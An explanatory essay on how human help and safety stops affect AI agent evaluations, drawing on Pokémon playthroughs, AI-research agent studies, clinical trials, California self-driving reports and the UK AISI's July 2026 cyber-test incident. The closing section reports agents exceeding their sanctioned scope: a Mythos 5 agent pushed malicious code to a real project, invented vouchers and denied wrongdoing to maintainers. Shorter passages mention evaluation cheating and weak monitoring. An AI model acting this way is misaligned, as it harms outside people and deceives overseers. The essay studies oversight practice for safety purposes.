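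The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from their containers, which supports the audit by confirming that this loophole existed. Cursor's copies predated that fix. The size of the drops rests on Cursor's own runs, and nothing Jain cites independently confirms it.

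## Human help during long runs: Pokémon and AI research

An evaluator can easily repeat a one-hour coding task if something goes wrong. Restarting a run that lasts weeks is expensive, and an operator who sees the agent stuck is tempted to help. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue while a developer kept improving its tools, then finished it again with no one stepping in. By 2026 evaluators had the same problem with agents that do AI research.

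### Two playthroughs of Pokémon Blue

In Pokémon Blue, the player explores a map, trains creatures for battle and gets through mazes and puzzles to become champion. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, began streaming Gemini's attempt at the game on 28 March 2025. Google later described the project in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, so Zhang's scaffold took facts such as the player's position from the game's memory and sent them to the model as text, along with a screenshot. It also kept a text map that filled in as Gemini explored, labelling each tile and counting visits to it. About every 100 turns, a summary replaced the recent history. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the first one's play and suggested what to do next, using only what it had learned in training. Two more copies, with specialised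 prompts, planned routes and solved boulder puzzles. Gemini played about as well when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game.

Zhang built much of this while Gemini was playing. On 14 April he added the route planner, which got Gemini through a maze on floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout dungeon, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He added the boulder tool after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in a late dungeon by itself and was progressing slowly on the others. He also edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because it was inventing routes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches.

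*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes what Zhang wrote on his Twitch page during the first run: "I don't give specific hints". His own notes, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), disclose one exception. He told Gemini to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the Lift Key, which it needed to continue, because a bug in the original game requires the second conversation. But the LessWrong post describes another instruction, to stay on floor B3F and solve the maze. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the instruction may have achieved nothing, but it did tell Gemini where the way forward was. Zhang's count of one hint therefore looks too low.

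| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Scaffold | Changed during play | Fixed |
| Model version | Experimental, 25 March | Preview, 6 May |
| Prompt | No instruction about earlier knowledge | Play as a newcomer and disregard earlier knowledge of the game |
| Seafoam Islands, a hard optional dungeon | Skipped | Completed |

For the second run, which started on 22 May, Zhang promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. In that case, he would fix the problem and restart the game from the beginning.

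The second run took half as long, even though Gemini also completed an extra dungeon. The speedup can't all be attributed to the fixed scaffold, because the model version and the prompt changed too. Gemini had previously spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard, which exists only in later remakes of the game. The new prompt seems to have prevented some mistakes of this kind. The first run's 813 hours do not measure any single system, since Gemini played the early part without tools that it had by the end.

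The second run shows that Gemini could finish the game without help during play. Gemini still relied on Zhang's earlier help, because he had designed the tools after seeing where it got stuck in the same game. A different game would have been a better test of whether the scaffold was generally useful.

Later models have gone well beyond these results. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, Gemini 3 Pro finished one in 173 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed. The games and scaffolds varied, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

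### Why Claude's playthrough was a poor comparison

Anthropic had already used the nearly identical Pokémon Red to show Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress, in a stream run by its employee David Hershey. When the LessWrong post appeared, Gemini had got almost twice as far in the game as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000.

The two scaffolds gave the models different information and navigation tools. Gemini had more detailed text labels and a map of explored areas, and both models had trouble understanding the screen without such help. Claude had a tool that walked it to any reachable point on the screen. Gemini's route planner could cover much longer distances, but only through areas it had already explored, and viewers disagreed about which tool was better. The action counts are not comparable either. Google warns that other Pokémon agents may define an action differently or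 press more buttons in each one.

Luck also mattered. Claude took very different amounts of time to leave one early cave on different attempts. The LessWrong post estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year. Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

The post also mentions early tests of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in another scaffold, where the differences between them were fairly subtle. Without a refined scaffold, all the models struggled to leave the first room.

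### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached a goal from the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had reached the goal.

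One of these metrics was coding agents' success rate on tasks from OpenAI's researchers. The company grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI gives this figure without explaining what it counts as an intervention. A researcher might approve a command, answer a question, correct a mistake or replace the agent's whole plan. A task with one approval and a task with 20 corrections both fall under "1 or more interventions". OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The remaining tasks may have been easier if they had clear tests of success, because the agents could use those tests to check their own work.

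The figure is consistent with the announcement, because the definition of an intern includes human direction. But "direction" could mean assigning a task and reading the result, or steering the agent throughout. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the multi-day tasks in its definition probably need at least as much help as the 4-to-8-hour ones.

The agents' unaided success rate on the 4-to-8-hour tasks was less than half their overall success rate. The unaided rate could understate what they can do alone, since a busy researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have recovered without help.

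### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, steered their agents much less. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

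The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had a computer with internet access, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credit for graphics processors.

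Kirgis and colleagues intervened in three ways:

- They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. After each crash, the patched scaffold started a new session and directed the agent to its project files.
- They extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours. The agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", and had listed what they would do with more time.
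- They asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to understand.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Africa objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied and measured them by counting typical words, although it had trained the model on text full of those words. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Both graders still found the writing hard to follow after the rewrite.

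The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the graders found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents completed all the engineering without human help. That is accurate only if the OpenClaw patch counts as repairing the test set-up.

Help makes a success harder to interpret, but it makes these agents' failures more convincing. The agents had an extra day and feedback on their writing, and the graders still firmly rejected their papers. The Personas agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

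The crashes may have contributed to the agents' failures, because each one made the agent lose some of its accumulated context. The patch restarted the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent 5 times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered, since both agents failed in similar ways. But two runs on different questions aren't enough to tell, and the agent with more restarts got the lower grade.

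To check whether the scaffold was to blame, they repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. When the agent stopped early, the software automatically restarted it with a new AI review. Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset suited to the question, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

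Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Both graders also co-authored the study, and its core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team disclosed this and released the reviews. Some of the faults don't depend on the graders' opinions, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans further tests.

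These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's researchers assigned well-defined tasks and could correct the agents along the way. Nobody told the TabPFN agent halfway through that its evidence was too narrow, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether a few sentences from an expert would have led to a much better paper.

### Is the success rate 40% or 70%?

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 20 research tasks. The agent completes 8 without help and 6 after a person intervenes, and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% (8/20) unaided and 70% (14/20) with help allowed. A person intervened in 43% (6/14) of the successes, a lower share than OpenAI reported.

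As with METR's cheating runs, nobody knows how the six assisted tasks would have ended without help. The agent's unaided success rate on these tasks is therefore between 40% and 70%, assuming that help never caused a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

A record of the help given in each case narrows this range. Suppose that in two of the six cases, a technician renewed an expired password. In one, the agent stopped early and the operator told it to continue. In the other three, an expert pointed out an error in the agent's method.

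| Successes counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided only | 8 | 40% |
| Plus renewed passwords | 10 | 50% |
| Plus the instruction to continue | 11 | 55% |
| Plus the expert's corrections | 14 | 70% |

Someone who wants to know whether the agent can do the research could reasonably use the 50% figure, because renewing a password is a repair to the set-up. The 55% figure doesn't test whether the agent can judge when its work is finished, which is a weakness in some models. According to a leaderboard note cited by Kirgis and colleagues, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models. The 70% figure is right for a customer who will have a similar expert available.

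### What to write down

An intervention log should record when each intervention happened, what triggered it, who acted, exactly what they said or changed, and whether the help included information about the solution.

The time of an intervention shows how far the agent had got alone and how long it had been stuck. A person who steps in after two minutes can't know whether the agent would have recovered. The trigger shows who noticed the problem. An agent that asked for a password found the obstacle itself. When an expert noticed a wrong result, the expert also did the checking. The exact words are necessary because "check your units" and "divide by 1,000" could both appear in a summary as "gave feedback". The helper's identity matters because someone who knows the answer can steer the agent without meaning to.

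Published accounts of the Pokémon and research runs would fill in such a log only partly:

| Intervention | Time | Trigger | Change | Information about the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's route planner | 14 April 2025 | Gemini could not solve a maze | Added a copy of Gemini that plans routes | A method, but not the route |
| Zhang's Lift Key hint | Not in his notes | A bug in the game | Told Gemini to talk to an enemy twice | The exact action needed |
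| OpenClaw patch by Kirgis and colleagues | Partway through the runs | Crashes | Restarted the session with a short summary of the error | None |
| Deadline extension by Kirgis and colleagues | Near the five-day deadline | Drafts rated "Weak Reject" | Added 24 hours | None |
| Rewrite request by Kirgis and colleagues | After the agents submitted their papers | Unreadable prose | Asked for a more accessible version | Pointed out a fault that affects the grade |

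The last column often requires judgement. Zhang's route planner contained no map of the maze, but it revealed to Gemini that route planning was the problem to solve. With the exact words, readers can judge for themselves.

The log also has to include any help given on failed tasks. If people helped on all six of those too, help worked in 6 of 12 cases, whereas if they helped only on tasks that later succeeded, it worked every time. The 70% success rate is the same either way, but the value of having a helper is very different. An unaided result also needs a log, even if the only entry is that nobody intervened.

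### Should evaluators allow help?

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for allowing human help. They want to learn early what agents can do under favourable conditions, because such abilities may soon become widespread. When there are only a few long runs, a person can also fix problems that would cause spurious failures, such as a server crash or a CAPTCHA, and let the agent continue.

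In their first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store at a cost of about $1,000. It needed one intervention that Kapoor and colleagues consider avoidable, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. Discarding the run would have been wasteful, but this obstacle was less incidental than a server failure, since keeping track of login details is arguably part of a job that lasts for days. Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every intervention and warn that results can otherwise overstate how well an agent works alone.

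Allowing help also resembles real use, since companies don't usually let an agent fail for a week when an employee could correct it in a minute. OpenAI's figures describe work done with this kind of help, and an unaided test would underestimate how useful its agents are to its researchers.

The argument for a ban is that help hides where the model gets stuck. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. If a supervisor had told it to keep looking, the paper might have been better, but readers would not have learned how early the agent stops exploring. Help also makes results harder to reproduce, because another evaluator's staff may know more or step in sooner. Even a strict ban needs an exception for danger, just as a safety driver must be able to take the wheel of a self-driving car.

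Evaluators can often get both an unaided and an aided result from the same run. They let the agent work until it stops or uses up its budget, then record the unaided result and save the state of its computer. A person then helps, and the agent continues from the saved state with a fixed additional budget. A second copy gets the same extra budget without help, which shows whether the agent needed the help or just more time. This costs more than a single run, but far less than repeating a week of work from the beginning. The method fails only when an obstacle stops the agent so early that the unaided result is meaningless. The evaluator should then repair the set-up and start again.

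The assisted result should include how much time people spent helping. An agent that needs ten minutes of help on a six-hour task saves a researcher most of a day, but one that needs five hours of help saves very little. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, so its researchers could not watch every agent closely. A test in which an expert watches one agent all day would overestimate how well agents perform under those conditions.

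## Safety interventions in clinical trials and self-driving tests

Medicine and the car industry had to decide when a person may interrupt a test for safety long before AI evaluators did. A doctor running a drug trial may depart from the protocol to protect a patient. In California, companies testing self-driving cars start with a driver behind the wheel who can take over, and for more than a decade they had to report how often drivers did so. Both kinds of intervention protect people, but they distort the results if nobody accounts for them.

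### When a doctor may break the protocol

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug trials so that its member countries can accept one another's data. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the current rules, the main part of which took effect in Europe in July 2025. The rules divide responsibility among three parties. The sponsor, usually a drug company, organises the trial and is responsible for it. The investigator, usually a doctor, runs it at a hospital or clinic. An ethics committee reviews the protocol before the first patient joins, and only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator may vote.

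Changes to the protocol need the committee's approval in advance, unless they are purely logistical or administrative. The main exception is that an investigator may deviate from the protocol without asking anyone when this is "necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard(s) to trial participants".

Suppose a protocol calls for five daily infusions, and a patient's blood pressure falls dangerously after the second, so the investigator skips the third. She must then record the deviation, promptly tell the sponsor, and report the hazard and her response to the ethics committee and, where the law requires it, the regulator. The sponsor has to find the cause and consider whether to change the protocol for everyone. An amendment, such as a slower infusion for all patients, goes through the normal approval process.

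The exception covers only immediate hazards to people in the trial, so slow recruitment or disappointing results don't qualify. The guideline specifies only "prompt" reports and leaves any deadline in hours or days to national rules.

Investigators must document every deviation, whether they made it for safety or by mistake. For each trial, the sponsor defines which deviations are important, meaning they could seriously affect the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. The investigator must explain these deviations and, where possible, prevent them from happening again. Anyone who analyses the trial can therefore see which patients missed a dose and why.

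In many trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, because knowing could influence their judgement. But in an emergency, such as a patient collapsing, a doctor may need to find out which one that patient received. The sponsor must provide a quick way to look this up without revealing anyone else's treatment, so that the emergency affects only one patient's data.

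### Who can stop a trial

An investigator can pull out of a trial, the sponsor can end it, and the ethics committee can withdraw its approval. Whoever acts must explain why to the others, and the investigator must make sure participants receive suitable treatment and follow-up.

A trial's sponsor and doctors are badly placed to judge the results as they come in. The sponsor may lose a lot of money if the trial stops, and doctors who learned that one group was doing better might treat their patients differently. A sponsor can therefore appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the safety data and the main results at intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The European Medicines Agency's text requires such a committee to have relevant expertise, manage its members' conflicts of interest, follow written procedures and document its decisions.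 But the sponsor usually chooses whether to have a committee, and the committee can only make recommendations.

One trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, tested whether pills combining oestrogen and progestin protected healthy women from heart disease after menopause. It enrolled 16,608 women and was planned to last about eight and a half years. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because evidence of increased breast cancer risk had crossed a limit the researchers had set in advance, and an overall index of harms and benefits also favoured the placebo.

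That July, the investigators reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that 166 of the 8,506 women taking hormones had developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 124 of the 8,102 taking a placebo. After adjustment, the risk was 26% higher with hormones (95% confidence interval 0 to 59%), or about 8 extra cases a year per 10,000 women. The women taking hormones also had more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots in the lungs, but fewer hip fractures and colorectal cancers.

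### Why early stopping exaggerates an effect

When a committee stops a trial because of a striking result, part of that result is often luck. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%, a benefit of 2 points. The trial is to give 1,600 patients the drug and 1,600 a placebo, and a committee checks the results halfway. With 800 patients in each group, the standard error of the measured benefit is

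√(0.10 × 0.90/800 + 0.08 × 0.92/800) = 0.0143

or about 1.4 points. The committee will stop the trial if the measured benefit is at least 4 points, which is 2.8 standard errors.

Since the true benefit is only 2 points, the trial can reach this limit only when chance makes the drug look better than it is, which happens about 8% of the time. Every trial that stops halfway reports at least twice the true benefit, with an average of about 4.65 points. Trials that run to the end slightly underestimate it, at about 1.9 points on average, because the trials with the highest halfway results have already stopped.

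Committees set such high limits because each additional check of the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If a committee applied the usual 5% significance level at each of five evenly spaced checks, a drug with no effect would produce a "significant" result in about 14% of trials. A high limit prevents most of these errors, but it makes the estimated benefit more exaggerated in the trials that do stop early.

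The same reasoning applies to harm. The 26% increase in breast cancer could be too high, because the board acted once the measured harm was large enough. Chlebowski and colleagues reported in 2010 that the increase was 25% after an average of 11 years, which suggests little exaggeration, although the women had been off the pills for about half that time. The board had to decide whether thousands of women should keep taking the pills, and for that decision the direction of the effect mattered more than its exact size.

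Stopping a test early biases the results when the results trigger the stop. Ending an AI test because a data centre has flooded leaves the evaluator with less data but does not bias it. If the evaluator instead ends the test as soon as the model's score crosses a danger threshold, the score is probably too high. In its 2024 protocol, METR asks for a statistical correction in the opposite case, when a developer repeats a test until the result looks safe enough.

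### California's disengagement reports

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving tests on the state's roads. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For cars without a driver, the definition covered any deactivation needed to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The count did not have to include takeovers made simply to park at the end of a shift.

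Each company had to report how many miles every car drove in autonomous mode each month. For each disengagement, it had to give the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. It also had to describe the cause, such as bad weather or roadworks, in language a non-technical reader could understand. These reports closely resemble a log of interventions in an AI test, except that companies did not have to report how long the problem had lasted.

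Test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published figures from the DMV's data for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
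| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog is campaigning against a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner, that would limit the companies' liability. Its press release *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* claims that Nuro's cars could not travel 700 miles without a person stepping in. This mistakes an average for a maximum. If disengagements occurred at random at Nuro's average rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none.

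Zoox's cars went three times as far as Waymo's between disengagements, a gap too large for chance alone to explain. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but its 95% confidence interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement is still well above Waymo's 17,000 to 22,000. The gap doesn't show that Zoox had the better car, and the California DMV warns that it did not intend the disengagement reports for comparing companies.

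### Why miles per disengagement ranks cars badly

Companies test on different roads. Suppose car A averages 10,000 miles per disengagement in the city and 100,000 on the highway, while car B averages 8,000 and 80,000. Car A is better on both. If A does 90% of its driving in the city and B does 90% on the highway, A averages about 11,000 miles per disengagement overall and B about 42,000, so the worse car looks almost four times as good.

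The reports also left out driving under deployment permits, which let companies offer a commercial service. Waymo has such a service in California, so its figures omit much of its most routine driving. Disengagement rates also depend on what a company chooses to test. Waymo's rate rose from 0.033 to 0.126 per 1,000 miles between 2020 and 2021, and the company attributed the rise to a new vehicle.

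Drivers also differ in how soon they take over, and companies differ in what they report. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, describes cases in which a driver takes over but the car handles the situation on its own in a later simulation. Some companies might report such an event and others might leave it out. In 2023 companies reported 6,570 disengagements, but AutoX, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz reported none. Simulating what would have happened without the driver is useful, but the company that runs the simulation has an interest in the result.

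The number of takeovers can change because drivers behave differently, even if the car stays the same. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, from the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes an analysis of California's reports for 2014 to 2019. Disengagements started by the technology became less frequent as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers rose slightly. DEKRA's Thomas Wagner suggests that drivers may have lost confidence in the technology or come to understand its limits better. Of these two explanations, only the loss of confidence would reflect badly on the cars.

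A public ranking also gives companies a reason to have their drivers intervene less. Suppose two identical cars each meet 100 doubtful situations in a million miles, and 10 of these would end in a crash if nobody acted. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and they do so 80 times. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 20 times. The first company reports 12,500 miles per disengagement and the second reports 50,000. The second company's car looks four times as good, although its drivers have less time to prevent the 10 crashes. The published figures don't prove that any company gave such an instruction, but a company could improve its ranking this way without improving its car.

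### What California counts now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the DMV dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The document describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only technical failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this discrepancy, companies could easily have differed over what to count too.

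According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will instead report system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck, and will give more detail on collisions. The California DMV's January draft, *Express Terms* (2026), defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the car's technology from reliably doing its share of the driving. A test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to such a failure.

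This is an improvement, because a company no longer looks worse when its drivers are careful. But someone still has to decide whether the car malfunctioned. If its software runs normally but misjudges the speed of a cyclist, one company might call this a malfunction and another might not. The hard-braking measure depends less on judgement. As proposed in February, it covers any braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Sensors can record this without the driver's input. But the measure can also count good driving, such as braking hard for a child who runs into the road, and it leaves out slow residential streets.

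### What AI evaluators can borrow

The most useful idea from medicine is to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene. An investigator who sees a patient in danger can act without first calling a committee, and an operator who sees an agent attacking a third party's server should be able to do the same. An AI protocol should name the people who may stop a run and the events that justify stopping it. The UK AI Security Institute faced such a decision in July 2026.

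The medical exception would need different wording for AI tests because it protects participants, and an AI agent is more likely to harm outsiders, such as a company whose computers it reaches by mistake. California's rule for driverless cars is a better model because it mentions the public. The state's new rules also let local emergency officials order self-driving cars out of an area and require the company to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Evaluators could similarly give network providers and other outsiders a contact who can shut down a test within a fixed time.

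A medical hazard report describes what happened, what the investigator did about it, and how the protocol should change. A report on an AI test could cover the same points, and the evaluator could send it to the model's developer and to anyone the agent affected. Publishing the number of safety stops is useful, but ranking models by that number would recreate California's problem, because developers that run their own tests would have a reason to let agents continue for longer.

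An independent judge would help most with the decision to resume. The operator wants to finish the test, the developer may want a good score, and after an incident both can convince themselves the problem is solved. A person or committee with no stake in the score could decide whether the test continues, changes or ends. A medical monitoring committee meets at intervals, which is far too slow to stop an agent that can send hundreds of commands in an hour, so the operator or an automatic monitor has to stop the agent before the judge takes over. The judge also needs options short of ending the test. California's DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. Similar restrictions for agents include running fewer copies at once or cutting off internet access.

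Most agent tests have no equivalent of a patient's consent. Trial participants learn about the risks before they join, and the investigator must tell them about new information that might affect their decision to take part. Their consent is part of why society accepts that some trials will harm people. The owner of a server that an agent breaks into has agreed to nothing and may not know about the test. The developer or evaluator can't consent for that person by approving the protocol, so evaluators have to keep the risk away from outsiders.

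An operator also lacks a test driver's view. Under the DMV's draft definition, the driver is expected to watch the road, supervise the car and be able to take over immediately. An operator reads commands and their output, often from many runs at once, and the consequences may appear on a machine the operator can't see. OpenAI's researchers, for example, already run too many agents to watch each one as closely as a test driver watches a car.

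A car is also simpler to stop than an AI agent. The DMV's draft describes a "minimal risk condition" in which the vehicle has come to a stable stop and is less likely to crash. Shutting down an agent does not recall the files it has sent or end the programs it has started on other computers. To reach the nearest equivalent of that condition, the operator has to cut the agent's network connection, cancel its passwords and access keys, save the state of the sandbox for investigators, and search for anything still running elsewhere.

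## Stopping a test for safety: the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July 2026 it shut down a hacking test after finding that some of the agents had targeted real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, as was standard in its cyber tests, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had no monitor following what they did online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with three other cases, in which a misconfiguration put its models online.

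### 122 runs with the internet on

A cyber range is a simulated network for agents to attack. To compare an existing range with a new one, AISI ran seven models on both, for a total of 122 attempts. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the seven, an agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves success. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

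AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the reasons for the two riskiest test conditions. Internet access let the agents download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers can't use the models without these filters. Each agent ran in a virtual machine separated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

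In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI's counts imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI stresses that the overwhelming majority of runs (92%) went as intended. But agents went out of bounds in about one in five runs of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners.

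Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One Mythos 5 agent left account details in public, with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge. Obsolete's newsletter article *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that two more Mythos agents and one GPT agent found and used this material. OpenAI confirms that Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left. Sol's record therefore depends partly on which other models AISI happened to be testing that week. An open internet connection lets one run change the conditions of another, and the usual formula for the standard error doesn't allow for that.

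In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a public software project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented people to vouch for the code, and sent messages to the project's maintainers. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the agent also submitted a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident. A maintainer refused to accept the code. The timeline of the episode in AISI's technical report, reproduced in a blog post (Willison, 2026), spans 34.5 hours.

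AISI found no resulting harm, but the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a stranger, suspicious of the code, had run it to see what it did. Less seriously, Sol opened accounts with outside services and exposed attack code meant for the range to the public internet. There is no evidence that any real system picked up the code.

### One hour from alert to shutdown

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's log within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. AISI declared a security incident and, within an hour of the alert, had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

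Stopping every run was right. The team could not yet know what the other agents had done, and some of those agents had already found the accounts and instructions that Mythos 5 had left online. Ending only one run would have left that material available to the rest.

Later that day AISI cut off access to the models. Its own account mentions only the most capable ones, while the legal news report *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from Out-Law, states that AISI disabled all the models under test for all users. AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. AISI told GitHub about the incident before making it public, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had approached.

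AISI notified OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication. That is slow if other evaluators were testing the same model under similar conditions, because they could have used those days to check their own set-ups. OpenAI has since promised to develop clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents.

### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the technical means to limit access in this one.

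AISI also had warnings before the test. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days before the test began, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked a real company. Obsolete reasonably asks why AISI then went ahead without better monitoring and network controls.

AISI's general security monitoring, which looks for odd traffic across its systems, raised the alarm because the agent used Tor. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, says a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, calls AISI's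 experiment good science but agrees that a purpose-built monitor should have been running from the start.

Such a monitor is harder to build for a hacking test than for most others. It can't flag every attack, because attacking is the task, so it has to check the target, for example by flagging any upload, new account or message outside the range. It will also make mistakes. If a monitor had caught 9 of AISI's 10 problem runs and flagged 5% of the other 112, it would have stopped about 15 runs, including about 6 with no problem. Blocking the single action and letting the agent continue wastes fewer runs, but finding that route closed may change what the agent tries next.

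Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. But in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole cause. Measuring how much they contributed would require comparing the correct and faulty prompts with everything else equal.

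AISI also hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, because it didn't think models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions. The outcome didn't surprise Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison was also unsurprised, given the open network and disabled classifiers.

Their explanation covers most, but not all, of what happened. According to Obsolete, the Mythos 5 agent first ruled out one attack method because it would cause real harm. It later concluded that it was working on the real GitHub, with real consequences, and continued anyway. Since the agent did not keep to a suitable limit it had stated for itself, a sentence in the prompt might not have stopped it either.

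### Did the model know its targets were real?

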